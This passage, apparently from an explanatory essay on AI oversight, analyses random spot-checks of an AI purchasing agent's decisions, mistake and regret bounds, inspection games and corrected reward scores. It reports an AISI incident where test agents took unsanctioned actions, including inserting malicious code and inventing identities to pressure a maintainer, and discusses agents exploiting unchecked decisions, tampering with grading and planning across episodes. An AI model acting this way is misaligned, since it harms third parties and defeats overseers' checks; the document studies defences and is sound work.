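To keep the chance of more than 100 bad decisions to at most 5%, p must be about 3%, or 295 checks a day for the purchasing agent. This is about three times the rate that gives an average of 100 bad decisions, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. To keep the chance to at most 1%, p must be 4.5%.

These rates apply to one error. If the approval model has ten, and the organisation wants a 95% chance that none of them causes more than 100 bad decisions, it needs a rate of about 5%. A limit on the total across all ten is easier to meet, because long and short runs of bad decisions partly cancel out. With a limit of 5,000 bad purchases, a trigger share of 1% and a day's delay, 25 checks a day keep the average total within the limit, but the actual total would exceed it almost half the time. About 39 checks a day reduce that chance to 5%.

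### Estimating the error rate is a different task

Organisations also use random checks to estimate how often a system goes wrong. If the true error rate is ε, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/ε. So if 3,000 checks find no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. The purchasing agent's reviewers could complete 3,000 checks in 30 days.

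The precision of this estimate depends on the number of checks, but the harm from an error depends on the share of decisions checked. Suppose the agent grows to 100,000 purchases a day while the reviewers still rate 100. They can still show in 30 days that the error rate is below 0.1%. But the check rate has dropped to 0.1%, so each error now leads to 1,000 bad purchases on average, instead of 100, by the time reviewers catch it. An error rate just below 0.1% would also allow almost 100 bad purchases a day.

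An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, shows how much a sample can miss even when the problem is fairly common. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers from a test of AI agents' hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had run the test 122 times across seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

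AISI's staff reviewed all 122 runs after the alert, using automated scans and expert reading. Suppose that they had instead read 12 at random, about a tenth. The chance of missing all ten would have been

C(112, 12)/C(122, 12) ≈ 34%,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten, they would have had to read 31. A sample of 12 would also miss any particular run about 90% of the time, and including a particular run with 95% probability takes 116 of the 122.

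Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's model Mythos 5, as did 43 of the 122 runs overall. A random check of 12 of those 43 would have missed all nine less than 4% of the time, but the staff would have needed a reason beforehand to focus on that model. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and it cautions that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Ten in 122 is therefore a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use, although the sampling arithmetic would be the same for any set of runs with that proportion.

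### How far the rate can fall over time

The limit M/p assumes that some available rule always agrees with the reviewers. Real reviewers are inconsistent, so even the best rule will sometimes differ from them. The number of mistakes then has no fixed limit, and theorists measure regret instead.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, study a forecaster that sees the true outcome only on request and can make a limited number of requests. The forecaster keeps a weight for each of N rules. In each of n rounds, it picks a rule at random in proportion to the weights, follows it, and incurs a loss between 0 and 1. It tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with probability m/n and requests the outcome only on heads, so it makes about m requests in all. After each request, it reduces every rule's weight according to that rule's loss divided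 by m/n, to make up for the outcomes it didn't see. At a rate of 1%, each observed loss counts 100 times. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also explain the method in their textbook, *Prediction, Learning, and Games*.

This is close to counterfactual oversight, with the requests as checks. The forecaster's expected regret is at most

n√(2 ln N/m).

No other method can do much better in every case. With two rules, any forecaster limited to m requests has an expected regret of at least 0.14·n/√m on some sequence of outcomes. With N rules, the lower bound is about 0.038·n√((log₂ N)/m), provided that N is a power of two and m is not too small.

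This is because a small number of ratings is not enough to detect a small difference reliably. Suppose that reviewers approve a certain kind of purchase either 52.5% or 47.5% of the time, and the forecaster does not know which. After 100 ratings, any method of guessing the rate has at least a 28% chance of being wrong. A wrong guess makes the forecaster's predictions 5 percentage points less accurate, so the average loss in accuracy is at least 1.4 percentage points. The lower bound for m = 100 gives the same figure.

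The upper and lower bounds depend on n, m and N in the same way, but their constants differ widely. With 1,024 rules and a target regret of 1% of decisions, the lower bound shows that the worst case requires at least about 150 ratings, while the upper bound guarantees success only with about 139,000. An organisation can use these results to predict how the number of checks it needs will grow, but not to calculate the exact number.

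If one rule is always right, regret is much smaller, of order n·ln(Nn)/m. This is nearly the same as M/p, because the check rate p is m/n and the number of corrections M is at most log₂ N with majority voting.

In the general bounds, the regret per decision depends on the number of ratings, m, and not on the number of decisions. With 1,024 rules, about 1,400 ratings are enough to keep regret below 10% of decisions, whether the agent makes 100,000 decisions or 10 million. The check rate is 1.4% in the first case and 0.014% in the second. As long as the world stays the same, the organisation needs a fixed number of checks, so it can check a smaller share of decisions as they accumulate.

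According to *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (2004), the conference version of the paper, a checking rate of order (ln n)(ln ln n)²/n is enough for the regret per decision to eventually approach zero. Leaving constants aside, the purchasing agent would need about 45 checks on its first day, a total of 111 by the end of its first year and 142 by the end of its tenth. But the result does not guarantee that regret will fall quickly. With 111 ratings and 1,024 rules, the upper bound on regret is still 35% of decisions.

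Such a schedule also controls the share of bad decisions, not their number. If the agent makes twice as many decisions with the same number of checks, the bound on regret per decision stays the same, but the bound on total regret doubles. A forecaster who sees every outcome can keep total regret to the order of √n. For a forecaster with limited requests to match that in the worst case, m has to grow in proportion to n, which means a constant check rate. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven) shows that about √n requests are enough when one rule is better than the others on average. For the purchasing agent, that is about 1,900 checks in the first year, or five a day. An organisation that has a fixed limit on bad decisions and cannot rule out adversarial errors should not rely on that condition. It needs a check rate of at least M/B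 for as long as the model may still need all M corrections.

The rate of random checks can fall only while the best rule stays the same, because regret compares the forecaster with a single rule used throughout. New suppliers, new kinds of fraud or a change in the organisation's own policy may make a different rule best. *Prediction Learning and Games* shows that if the best rule changes K times, regret against that changing sequence can reach the order of √(nK ln N), even when the forecaster sees every outcome. To keep the regret per decision the same, the forecaster needs about K times as many outcomes, which is roughly a fresh set of ratings for each change.

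A new version of the agent can have the same effect even if the market has not changed, because it may make purchases that the earlier ratings do not cover. A sensible schedule therefore raises the check rate after every retraining or major change and lowers it again as ratings accumulate. Buhl and colleagues argue that an AI research agent could be safe to use inside a company, but they explicitly assume that training continues to correct the agent throughout deployment, so that its error rate does not drift above the level the company can tolerate.

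### Mistakes that have not happened yet

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, pressed Christiano on this point in an online exchange. Dai first suggested that an online-learning guarantee might make later oversight unnecessary. If total regret has a fixed limit, developers could try to use up all of it during training, so that the system would have almost no mistakes left to make after deployment, even in unfamiliar situations.

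Christiano called that extremely infeasible. Developers would have to know the exact limit, which they do not, and find every possible mistake during training. He hoped instead to use the bound on total loss directly.

Dai replied that if a system's total regret is 1,000 below the proven limit, it could still answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without violating the guarantee. Christiano agreed but said developers could ask 1,001 times, which would probably still take a tiny fraction of the training time. He was thinking of a particular internal task, testing whether another model is robust. A test that fails 10% of the time can still be useful if developers repeat it often enough.

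That answer works when a wrong result wastes only computing time, but the purchasing agent's owners cannot make 1,001 purchases to get one sound one. If they have made seven of ten possible corrections, the lack of the other three can still lead to about 300 bad purchases at a check rate of 1%. A year without problems does not make those corrections less likely to be needed. Christiano also noted that a system can perform arbitrarily badly after deployment until it receives corrective data, which will generally come too late to prevent a catastrophic failure.

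Dai's last objection was that systems that learn from people might incur their remaining regret at any time after deployment, and developers would then have to provide more human feedback. By then, people may be far slower than the AI systems they oversee. Developers could wait for the feedback and fall behind competitors, or go ahead without enough of it to be safe.

Christiano accepted the premise and said that it applies to any machine-learning system, although a system that is not trying to follow human wishes can get its new training data from the world. He was discussing iterated amplification, his proposal for training AI systems by breaking hard tasks into easier ones. He was relatively optimistic that people could teach such a system enough to handle any later situation if the questions they were asked became very simple, or that the method could eventually work without people. He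 put the chance of one or the other above 50%, assuming that iterated amplification works at all. If neither happened, he was not sure that anything could be proved, but developers could still train on a wider range of situations and keep the human tasks abstract enough that changes in the details would not affect them. He expected this would probably be all right but said it needed more thought.

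Dai's point still holds for a system like the purchasing agent, whose reviewers judge whole purchases in a changing market. Its owners can safely reduce the check rate only if they have a reason, beyond a good recent record, to think few corrections remain.

### The correction count is unknown

M is the hardest number to supply. Mathematicians can calculate it for simple classes of rules, but they are still studying even these. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026), for example, concerns rules about as simple as "approve any price within a certain range".

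M can be infinite even for simpler rules. Suppose reviewers approve every price below a cut-off that the approval model does not know. An adversary can keep choosing prices between the highest one known to be acceptable and the lowest one known to be too high, making every prediction wrong indefinitely. But if prices are whole numbers of pounds up to a million, majority voting finds the cut-off in about 20 corrections. M is then finite only because prices cannot be arbitrarily close to the cut-off.

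Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025), in *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, prove similar results for networks whose artificial neurons each output one of two values. They assume that no input falls within a distance γ, called the margin, of the boundary where a neuron switches output. If this holds only for the first layer of neurons, for some networks every learner makes a number of mistakes that grows exponentially with the number of input features.

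Stronger assumptions give smaller bounds. If the answer depends on only k hidden combinations of the input features, about (1.5/γ)^(k+2) corrections are enough. For two combinations and a margin γ of 0.1, that is about 50,000 corrections. At a check rate of 1%, this would mean about five million bad decisions. If every neuron in a network of L layers has the margin, the bound is of order 1/γ^(4L+2), ignoring logarithmic factors. For three layers and a margin of 0.1, that is 100 trillion corrections.

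These are worst-case upper bounds, so a real approval model may need far fewer corrections, especially since language models start with much relevant knowledge from earlier training. Christiano notes in *Online guarantees and AI control* that a learner can use unrated data to reduce the feedback it needs, though not to eliminate it. Daniely and colleagues' results do not provide a usable value of M for any approval model in use. They found little earlier work on the question, and the networks they study are simpler than those that companies use.

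Uncertainty about the number of corrections needed matters more than any other term in the calculation. With a budget of 5,000 bad purchases and no delay, ten corrections would require 20 checks a day. The model that learned to avoid only exact copies of a fraudulent page needed 1,024 corrections, which would require 2,048 checks a day. With a trigger share of 1% and a day's delay, no rate of checks would be enough for that model.

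An organisation that cannot estimate M can still work out how many corrections its current arrangements allow, which is B/(1/p + s·k). At a check rate of 1%, with a trigger share of 1% and a day's delay, each error leads to about 200 bad purchases, so a budget of 5,000 allows 25 corrections. Reviewers can list the distinct errors they have corrected and compare the total with this figure. If the total passes 25 and new kinds of error still appear, either the check rate is too low for the budget or the corrections are too slow.

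## Drawing random checks and using their results

The limit M/p holds only if a bad decision is as likely to be checked as any other. If reviewers rate 1% of all purchases but almost none of the fraudulent ones, bad purchases can continue indefinitely. An organisation therefore has to give every decision the same chance of being checked. It also has to use the ratings well, because a training procedure can easily give a rare rating too little weight to matter.

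### Selecting after the decision

Christiano's Arbital essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* presents random checks as a remedy for two familiar problems with training data, which can become outdated or contain a coincidental pattern that does not hold when the system is used. For example, if every supplier that used a certain invoice layout in the training data was honest, an approval model might learn that reviewers approve invoices with that layout.

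The order of events matters. The agent makes its purchase, the organisation records it with the context a reviewer would need, and only then does the organisation toss the coin. The result does not exist when the agent chooses, so nothing about the choice can depend on it. If every decision d has the same probability p of a check, then

P(d | checked) = P(d) · p/p = P(d),

and the checked decisions have the same distribution as all the others. Christiano concludes that no noticeable difference can exist between the two groups, so a system that does well on the checked decisions must also do well on the rest. This holds even for an agent that would behave differently under observation, since it has no way to tell when a check is coming. A particular sample can still be unrepresentative by chance, especially where errors are rare.

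The guarantee fails whenever the chance of a check varies with something the system can detect. This can happen if staff choose the checks in advance and the system detects some trace of the choice, or if the selection follows a pattern the system can learn. It can also happen through reviewers' habits. If reviewers draw checks only from purchases made during office hours, weekend purchases have a check rate of zero, even if the overall rate is 1%. Drawing Monday's checks from the weekend's records would solve this. Reviewers who skip the most time-consuming cases also lower the rate for complicated purchases, which may contain the worst errors.

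Christiano considers the full scheme excessive for most purposes and would be surprised if researchers needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose their training data. He values the scheme mainly as a model for extreme cases. If a nearly perfect version is feasible, people can probably find a less demanding one that works. But using a secure generator takes almost no effort compared with reviewing, so an organisation that expects attackers has little reason not to use one.

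### Three ways to schedule the checks

In the simplest schedule, the organisation randomly chooses whether to check each decision, independently of the others. Nobody can then predict future checks from past ones, but the spacing is uneven. At a check rate of 1%, the purchasing agent's longest run without a check on a typical day is about 500 purchases. The reviewers' workload also varies, from about 80 to 120 checks on 19 days out of 20. If they stopped at 100 every day, purchases made late in the day would be less likely to be checked.

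The organisation could instead divide the purchases into blocks of 100 and check one at random in each block. This works well against a constant error, one that makes every purchase bad once it begins. In the worst case, the check falls on the first purchase in a block, the error begins with the second, and the next block's check falls on its last purchase. Reviewers then find the error on the 199th bad purchase. With independent draws, 13.5% of constant errors last longer than that. Blocks don't help against a rare error that appears at most once per block. Each bad purchase still has a 1% chance of being checked, so the error still causes an average of 100 bad purchases.

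Blocks have a serious weakness if anyone can see the checks as they happen. Once a reviewer has rated the 30th purchase in a block of 100, the last 70 will certainly go unchecked. On average, 49.5 of every 100 purchases come after the check, and an attacker who used only those would never trigger a correction.

Drawing the check after the block ends removes this weakness. When the agent makes a purchase, the chance that it will be checked is then always 1%, whatever anyone has seen before. A constant error still causes at most 199 bad purchases, but the average number rises because reviewers must wait for the block to finish.

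A third option is to keep independent draws but force a check after 299 unchecked purchases in a row. Someone who counts the purchases since the last check can predict the forced check and avoid it, but every other purchase still has a 1% chance of being checked.

| Schedule | Checks a day | Average bad purchases from a constant error | Maximum bad purchases from a constant error | Lowest chance of a check for someone who has seen all earlier checks |
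|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | about 100 | 100 | no limit | 1% |
| One per block, rated immediately | 100 | 59 | 199 | 0% |
| One per block, drawn after the block ends | 100 | 100 | 199 | 1% |
| Independent draws with forced checks | about 105 | 85 | 300 | 1% |

The averages assume that the error begins at a random moment and that corrections take effect immediately. For an organisation that keeps good records, drawing after each block seems best. It gives reviewers a steady workload and limits constant errors without revealing anything useful. The drawback is a short delay, since the purchasing agent completes a block in about 15 minutes.

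### When an exploit pays

An agent that can't predict which decisions will be checked can't save its good behavior for those decisions, but bad decisions may still score higher on average than good ones. Suppose that an honest purchase scores 0.7, while a purchase from the fraudulent supplier scores 1.0 if nobody checks it and 0 if a reviewer does. If each purchase has a probability p of being checked, the fraudulent purchase scores 1 − p on average, which beats the honest one whenever p is below 30%. To make honest purchases score higher, reviewers would have to check more than 3,000 of the purchasing agent's decisions a day.

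At a check rate of 1%, the exploit scores 0.99 on average. Reinforcement learning would therefore favour the exploit even if nothing in the agent resembled an intention to cheat. This continues until a check leads to a correction of the approval model. The organisation could instead lower the score that a checked exploit receives. To make the exploit score no better than an honest purchase, this score x has to satisfy

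0.99 · 1.0 + 0.01 · x = 0.7,

which gives x = −29. At a check rate of 0.1%, it would have to be −299.

Game theorists have studied similar problems since the Cold War. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The other side may tamper with what the inspector samples. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) write in *Inspection games in arms control* that the ideal inspection scheme is one that leads the inspected side to behave legally.

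The 30% threshold is a special case of a formula given by von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*:

p* = (d − c)/(a − b + d − c).

Here the inspected party's payoff for complying is a if there is an inspection and c if there isn't. Its payoff for a violation is b if there is an inspection and d if there isn't. In the purchasing example, a and c are both 0.7, b is 0 and d is 1.

Von Stengel also analyses an extended version of Dresher's game, in which the inspected party sees each inspection and play stops when the inspector catches a violation. With 100 periods, one inspection and no further penalty, the inspected party can commit an average of 49.5 violations without being caught, the same as the number of free purchases in a block. If getting caught also carries a penalty of b times the gain from a violation, its average payoff is 4,950/(100 + b) times that gain. A penalty of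 100 times the gain only halves the payoff. An inspection deters violations only while it remains unused, so the inspector's best response to a larger penalty is to save the inspection, making the last period 1 + b times as likely to be inspected as any other.

The inspector's best strategy in this game does not depend on how many violations the other side has planned or already committed. That suits reviewers, who cannot know how many bad purchases they have missed. But von Stengel proves that the strategy has this property only if the penalty is proportional to the gain. A fixed penalty for every rejected purchase would not meet this condition if some frauds involve boxes of paper and others involve large contracts.

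An inspector can also benefit from announcing a strategy and committing to it, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. Suppose that the organisation loses 1 when it checks an honest purchase, 10 when it misses an exploit, and 5 when it detects one, including the check. If every purchase is honest, checking seems wasteful and the reviewers are tempted to stop, which makes the exploit profitable again. Without a commitment, the game settles at a check rate of 30%, where one purchase in six is an exploit and the average loss is 1.67 per purchase. If the organisation commits to a rate just above 30%, an agent that responds to its average score has no reason to exploit, and the loss falls to about 0.3, all of it from the checks. The organisation can therefore publish its check rate safely if it keeps the individual draws unpredictable. It should also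 not cut the rate just because the checks keep finding no exploits.

### A score that is right on average

The organisation does not have to guess the size of the penalty. Let r̂ be the approval model's score for a decision and r the rating a human would give it. An unchecked decision keeps the score r̂, while a checked one receives

r̂ + (r − r̂)/p.

The average over the coin toss is

(1 − p) · r̂ + p · [r̂ + (r − r̂)/p] = r.

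The agent's expected score is therefore the human rating, no matter how large the approval model's errors are or where they occur. At a check rate of 1%, a checked exploit scores 1 − 100 = −99, which brings the exploit's average score down to its true value of 0. An honest purchase that the model rates correctly scores 0.7 whether or not anyone checks it. Larger errors bring larger penalties, and a good purchase that the model underrates receives a large bonus when a reviewer checks it.

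Dividing by p is essential, because if the organisation only replaces r̂ with r on checked decisions, the exploit still averages 0.99. Similarly, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that adding a few human labels to a large set of AI training labels does not generally remove the AI's bias, and may even reinforce it. A limit on extreme scores can also undo the correction. If the training procedure raises every score below −10 to −10, the exploit averages 0.89 and training favours it again.

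The correction makes scores noisier. The only random part of the corrected score is (r − r̂)/p, which the decision receives with probability p, so the variance is

(r − r̂)²(1 − p)/p.

With an error of 1 and a check rate of 1%, the variance is 99 and the standard deviation is about 10. Estimating the average of such scores to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about 40,000 decisions, about 400 of them checked. At a check rate of 10%, it takes about 3,600 decisions and 360 checks. At 0.1%, it takes about 400,000 decisions and 400 checks. The correction makes the average right at any check rate above zero, but the number of human ratings needed for a precise estimate hardly changes with the rate.

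The organisation needs this many checks for each kind of decision it wants to measure. If 1% of the agent's purchases come from the fraudulent supplier and 1% of all purchases are checked, it takes four million purchases, or 400 days, to collect 400 checks on that supplier. The agent can learn to avoid the exploit much sooner, because the gap between 0 and 0.7 is large enough that about eight checks separate the two averages by two standard errors. But until the first check, the agent receives only scores of 1.0 for the exploit, and the correction has no effect.

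The correction also depends on the recorded check rate. If the organisation divides by p but the true rate is p′, the average score becomes

r̂ + (p′/p)(r − r̂).

This equals r if either the approval model or the recorded rate is right, a property that statisticians call double robustness. If reviewers abandon half of the checks on fraudulent purchases, the exploit averages 0.5, which is still lower than an honest purchase. If they abandon 80%, it averages 0.8, which is higher. Reviewers who skip difficult cases therefore weaken the correction where the approval model is likely to be wrong.

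The check rate can differ between decisions if the organisation records the rate for each one and uses it in the formula. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses this to collect more labels where a model is uncertain. Very low rates are risky because a wrong decision with a check rate of 0.1% can receive a score of about −1,000. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) traces poor results from sampling at varying rates to extreme probabilities, and reduces the problem by moving the rates partway towards a uniform rate.

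### Measuring a model's bias with a small sample

Survey statisticians developed this kind of correction long before language models. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces the division by p to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952 and the addition of a model's predictions to Cassel and colleagues in 1976. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapted the approach to modern machine learning. To estimate the average human rating, they take the model's average prediction on N unlabelled cases and subtract its average overestimate on n labelled ones. The 95% confidence interval is

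± 1.96 √(σ²₁/n + σ²₂/N),

where σ²₁ is the variance of the model's errors and σ²₂ is the variance of its predictions.

For example, reviewers check 3,000 of the purchasing agent's 300,000 purchases in a month. The approval model predicts that they would approve 95% of all purchases. Among the 3,000 checked, it wrongly predicts approval 135 times and rejection 15 times. It therefore overestimates approval by 120/3,000, or 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 91%, give or take 0.8 points. Without the model, the same 3,000 ratings would give a margin of 1.0 point, and reviewers would need to check about 5,000 purchases to reduce it to 0.8. A more accurate model would save them more time.

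This method averages over the checks that reviewers actually made, so it avoids some of the noise in the corrected score. If the model overrated every decision by exactly 1, one check would reveal the whole error. If it overrated half of the decisions by 1 and underrated the other half by 1, an estimate to within 0.1 would again take about 400 checks.

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the model is independent of the labelled cases, so an organisation that trains its approval model on a rating cannot use that rating to measure the model's error. But it can use each rating first to correct the old model's scores and then to train the new one.

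A poor model does not have to make the estimate worse. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the estimator that multiplies every prediction by a weight λ. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. With a suitable λ, its variance is no greater than that of an estimate from the human labels alone, since setting λ to zero removes the predictions.

Researchers now use these methods to correct language models that judge other models' answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests a feature that makes an AI system write more plainly. The judge gives longer answers higher scores, and plain writing is shorter. On 60 items, the judge rates the plain version 0.08 points lower, with a confidence interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the feature seems to make no difference. The student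 then labels 15 random items from each version without knowing which version each came from, and the corrected result shows that the feature helps. The judge is still biased, but the labels show how large its bias is, which they can do only because the student chose the items at random and labelled them well.

More judgements from the model cannot replace human labels in this calculation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that one part of the variance shrinks as model judgements are added, but another shrinks only with more human labels. In the purchasing example, even an unlimited number of unchecked purchases would leave a margin of about 0.8 points. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to cases where people rate single documents but the measure covers a whole list of search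 results. An organisation faces a similar mismatch if its reviewers rate single purchases but it wants to judge suppliers.

### Using the correction in training

Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to training on preferences. They calculate the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, from a large set of AI preferences. On a smaller set with human labels, they calculate the loss with the AI's preferences and subtract the loss with the human ones. This difference estimates the bias that the AI's preferences introduce, so they subtract it from the loss on the large set. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, they report results close to those of a model trained entirely on human labels.

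Their human labels may be for answers from an old system rather than the new one in training, so they weight each labelled pair of answers by how much more likely the new system is to produce it. If each answer in a pair is ten times more likely under the new system, the pair gets a weight of 100. Large weights make the correction noisy, and weighting can't correct for answers that the old system never produced. Random checks on the agent's current decisions avoid both problems, because the labelled cases come from the system that needs the correction.

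*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies double robustness to preference training. Its method is designed to tolerate errors in either the preference model or the reference policy, which is the system that training starts from.

Some corrections need only the approval model's overall error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) considers automatic verifiers that accept or reject an answer. If a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a right one with probability ρ₁, the corrected reward is

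(R − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁),

where R is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. With ρ₀ at 10% and ρ₁ at 20%, an accepted answer earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. Right answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0.

This works if every wrong answer has the same chance of being misjudged, and so does every right answer. Adversarial errors break that assumption. If the verifier always accepts a particular exploit, the exploit always receives a reward of 1.29, which is more than a right answer receives on average. The formula also applies the same shift and scale to every reward, so it cannot change which answers score highest. A correction based on random checks can change the ranking, because each decision has its own chance of receiving a human rating.

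### What random selection leaves unsolved

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, connects Christiano's scheme to Stuart Armstrong's proposed "counterfactual oracle", a question-answering system that receives its reward only in episodes where its answer is erased before anyone reads it. Wei Dai explains that, in machine-learning terms, an erased episode is one selected for training. He describes the oracle as supervised learning that never stops and draws its training episodes at random.

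It also needs independent labels. The people who produce a label may see the question but should not see the system's answer, because the answer could lead them to give a label that matches it. The purchasing agent's reviewers can only partly meet this condition. The organisation can hide the approval model's prediction from them, but they have to see the purchase they are rating.

Wei Dai lists several remaining problems. When conditions change, the system may behave badly, perhaps even malignly, while it is still learning. A system that cannot predict a person exactly may approximate them with someone human-like who has different values. The system may also come to believe that it is in a simulation whose operators will one day alter its training signal, a variant of the simulation problem that Christiano raised.

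The system may also predict that a hostile party will take control of the ratings, and start serving that party in advance. If a fraudster is likely to take over the reviewers' accounts before the ratings arrive, an accurate prediction of those ratings would reflect the fraudster's wishes. Longer delays between decisions and ratings leave more time for such a takeover.

Christiano's last problem is that training may produce a system that pursues something other than the objective it was trained on. He had first argued that the system cannot cheat if a secure program only compares its answer with an independent label. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the grading still happens on a physical machine, which the system might find a way to affect. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, does not optimise for such tampering, so whether the system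 tampers depends on the kind of model that training happens to produce.

Wei Dai agreed, and explained that a model trying to make accurate predictions behaves identically to one trying to make the recorded error small in every training episode without tampering. Checks on behaviour therefore cannot distinguish the two, even at a check rate of 100%. He later added that a model trying to be accurate might also change the label to match its prediction. Developers would need a model that acts as if it had no influence on the label, which he considered a rather unnatural kind of agent.

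Participants also discussed whether a model might sacrifice performance in one episode to do better in later ones. Christiano said that most algorithms in use are known to optimise performance within each episode, at least roughly. Evan Hubinger, who also works on AI safety, still found it plausible that training could produce models that look further ahead, because such models might be simpler or easier to find. He thought this especially likely where episodes have no clear boundaries, as in the real world. The purchasing agent's choice of supplier, for example, affects the offers it receives later. If it learned to plan across purchases, it could make a series of small, acceptable orders that left the organisation dependent on one supplier. Reviewers who rated each order separately might approve them all.

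## Directing checks to where predictions disagree

Most random checks fall on decisions the approval model already gets right. They waste the most effort when the errors that matter affect only a tiny fraction of possible decisions. In the prime-counting scheme, for example, a random path through the halves of the range reached the mistake about the number 1 only once in 8,000 attempts. Christiano concludes that the scheme needs a way to direct the learner's attention to the questions most likely to have surprising answers.

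A second predictor would make the search much shorter. Suppose it treats 1 correctly and agrees with the first predictor about every other number. The two then disagree about the whole range. If each is consistent with itself, they must also disagree about exactly one half, because disagreements about both halves would cancel out. Repeatedly halving the range and keeping the disputed half leads to 1 in at most 13 steps, and one human check there shows which predictor is right.

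### One human answer for 100,000 questions

In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, Christiano turns this idea into a formal problem. Each day, a system answers 100,000 questions by predicting what a human would say, and its developers have time to get a real human answer to only one of them. A day goes well if all 100,000 predictions are acceptable, and badly otherwise. The mix of questions stays the same from day to day. The developers want to choose the questions for the human so that as few days as possible go badly, even if the errors are adversarial.

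Christiano scores predictions by log loss, in bits. A predictor loses one bit more than another whenever it gives half as much probability to the human's answer. He assumes that some predictor, which he calls GoodEnough, always makes acceptable predictions. He also assumes that any predictor is acceptable if its expected loss over a day's questions is within one bit of GoodEnough's. The developers do not have GoodEnough itself, but they have a predictor whose total loss, on any sequence of questions with human answers, is at most 10 bits higher than GoodEnough's.

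If they pick a question at random each day, they can have 1,000,000 bad days, which is more than 2,700 years. On a bad day, their predictor's expected loss over all 100,000 questions is at least one bit higher than GoodEnough's, so a random question uses up at least 1/100,000 of a bit on average. The allowance of 10 bits can therefore last 10 × 100,000 days. This is the limit M/p again, where M is now 10 bits instead of the number of corrections, and the check rate p is 1/100,000.

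Christiano doubts that any method can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. Suppose that 1,024 models seem equally likely to be right, and that each gives an unusual answer to one question, different for each model, and the usual answer to all the others. A predictor that averages the models gives the right model's unusual answer a probability of 1/1,024, which is a log loss of 10 bits. Each human answer can confirm or rule out only one model, so the developers may need about 1,000 days to find the right one, and every day until then is bad.

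They can match that figure if they can list the hypotheses and at least one in 1,000 is as good as GoodEnough. Each day, they ask the human the question on which the remaining hypotheses disagree most. In the simplest case, every hypothesis gives a definite answer and the system follows the majority. On a bad day, the majority must differ from the good hypotheses on some question, so at least a thousandth of the original hypotheses are in the minority there. The most contested question divides the hypotheses at least as evenly, so the human's answer rules out at least another thousandth. There can therefore be fewer than 1,000 bad days. If every question divided the hypotheses in half, ten answers would be enough.

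### Predictors that nobody can look inside

A trained neural network gives one prediction for each question. It does not contain a list of hypotheses that its developers can compare, so they cannot see which other predictions would have fitted the training data equally well.

They could use the predictor itself to find questions it will answer badly. If it finds one, the human's answer teaches it a great deal. If it misses one that exists, it can learn from that mistake too, though progress may be exponentially slower. However, a large loss on a question doesn't always mean the predictor has something to learn from it. Suppose the organisation's reviewers approve a certain office chair half the time, depending on who is on duty. The purchasing agent's approval model loses one bit on every such chair, but GoodEnough would lose just as much, so rating more chairs teaches the model nothing.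 The model gives a fraudulent supplier's page a 99% chance of approval, so its expected loss there is only about 0.08 bits, and a search for the largest expected loss would send the reviewers to the chairs instead of that page.

The developers need to find the questions with the largest gap between their predictor and GoodEnough. Christiano knew of no way to estimate this gap without access to the hypotheses, and none of the standard ways of choosing questions seemed to work in the worst case. He was willing to make generous assumptions, such as that GoodEnough can predict which questions the developers' predictor will get wrong, and to let the developers make up questions for the human. He accepted that the problem might still be impossible, but a solution for idealised, extremely powerful predictors would at least rule out a realistic proof of impossibility.

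He also describes a harder version with a tree of questions. Suppose a user asks how many prime numbers can be written with 100 binary digits. To answer, a human might ask the system how many of them begin with 10, then how many begin with 101, and so on. Each string of up to 100 digits has its own question, so there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ questions. The system never answers most of them, but one absurd prediction deep in the tree can still spoil the final answer. If the system predicts that it would give an absurdly large number for primes that begin with 100100, it will predict a higher count for those that begin with 10010, and the error passes up to the top. Random checks don't work here, because their limit on bad days grows in proportion to the number of questions. Christiano thought that if this version has no solution, his plan for building capable systems out of predicted human answers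 faces a serious obstacle.

### Answering only when the predictors agree

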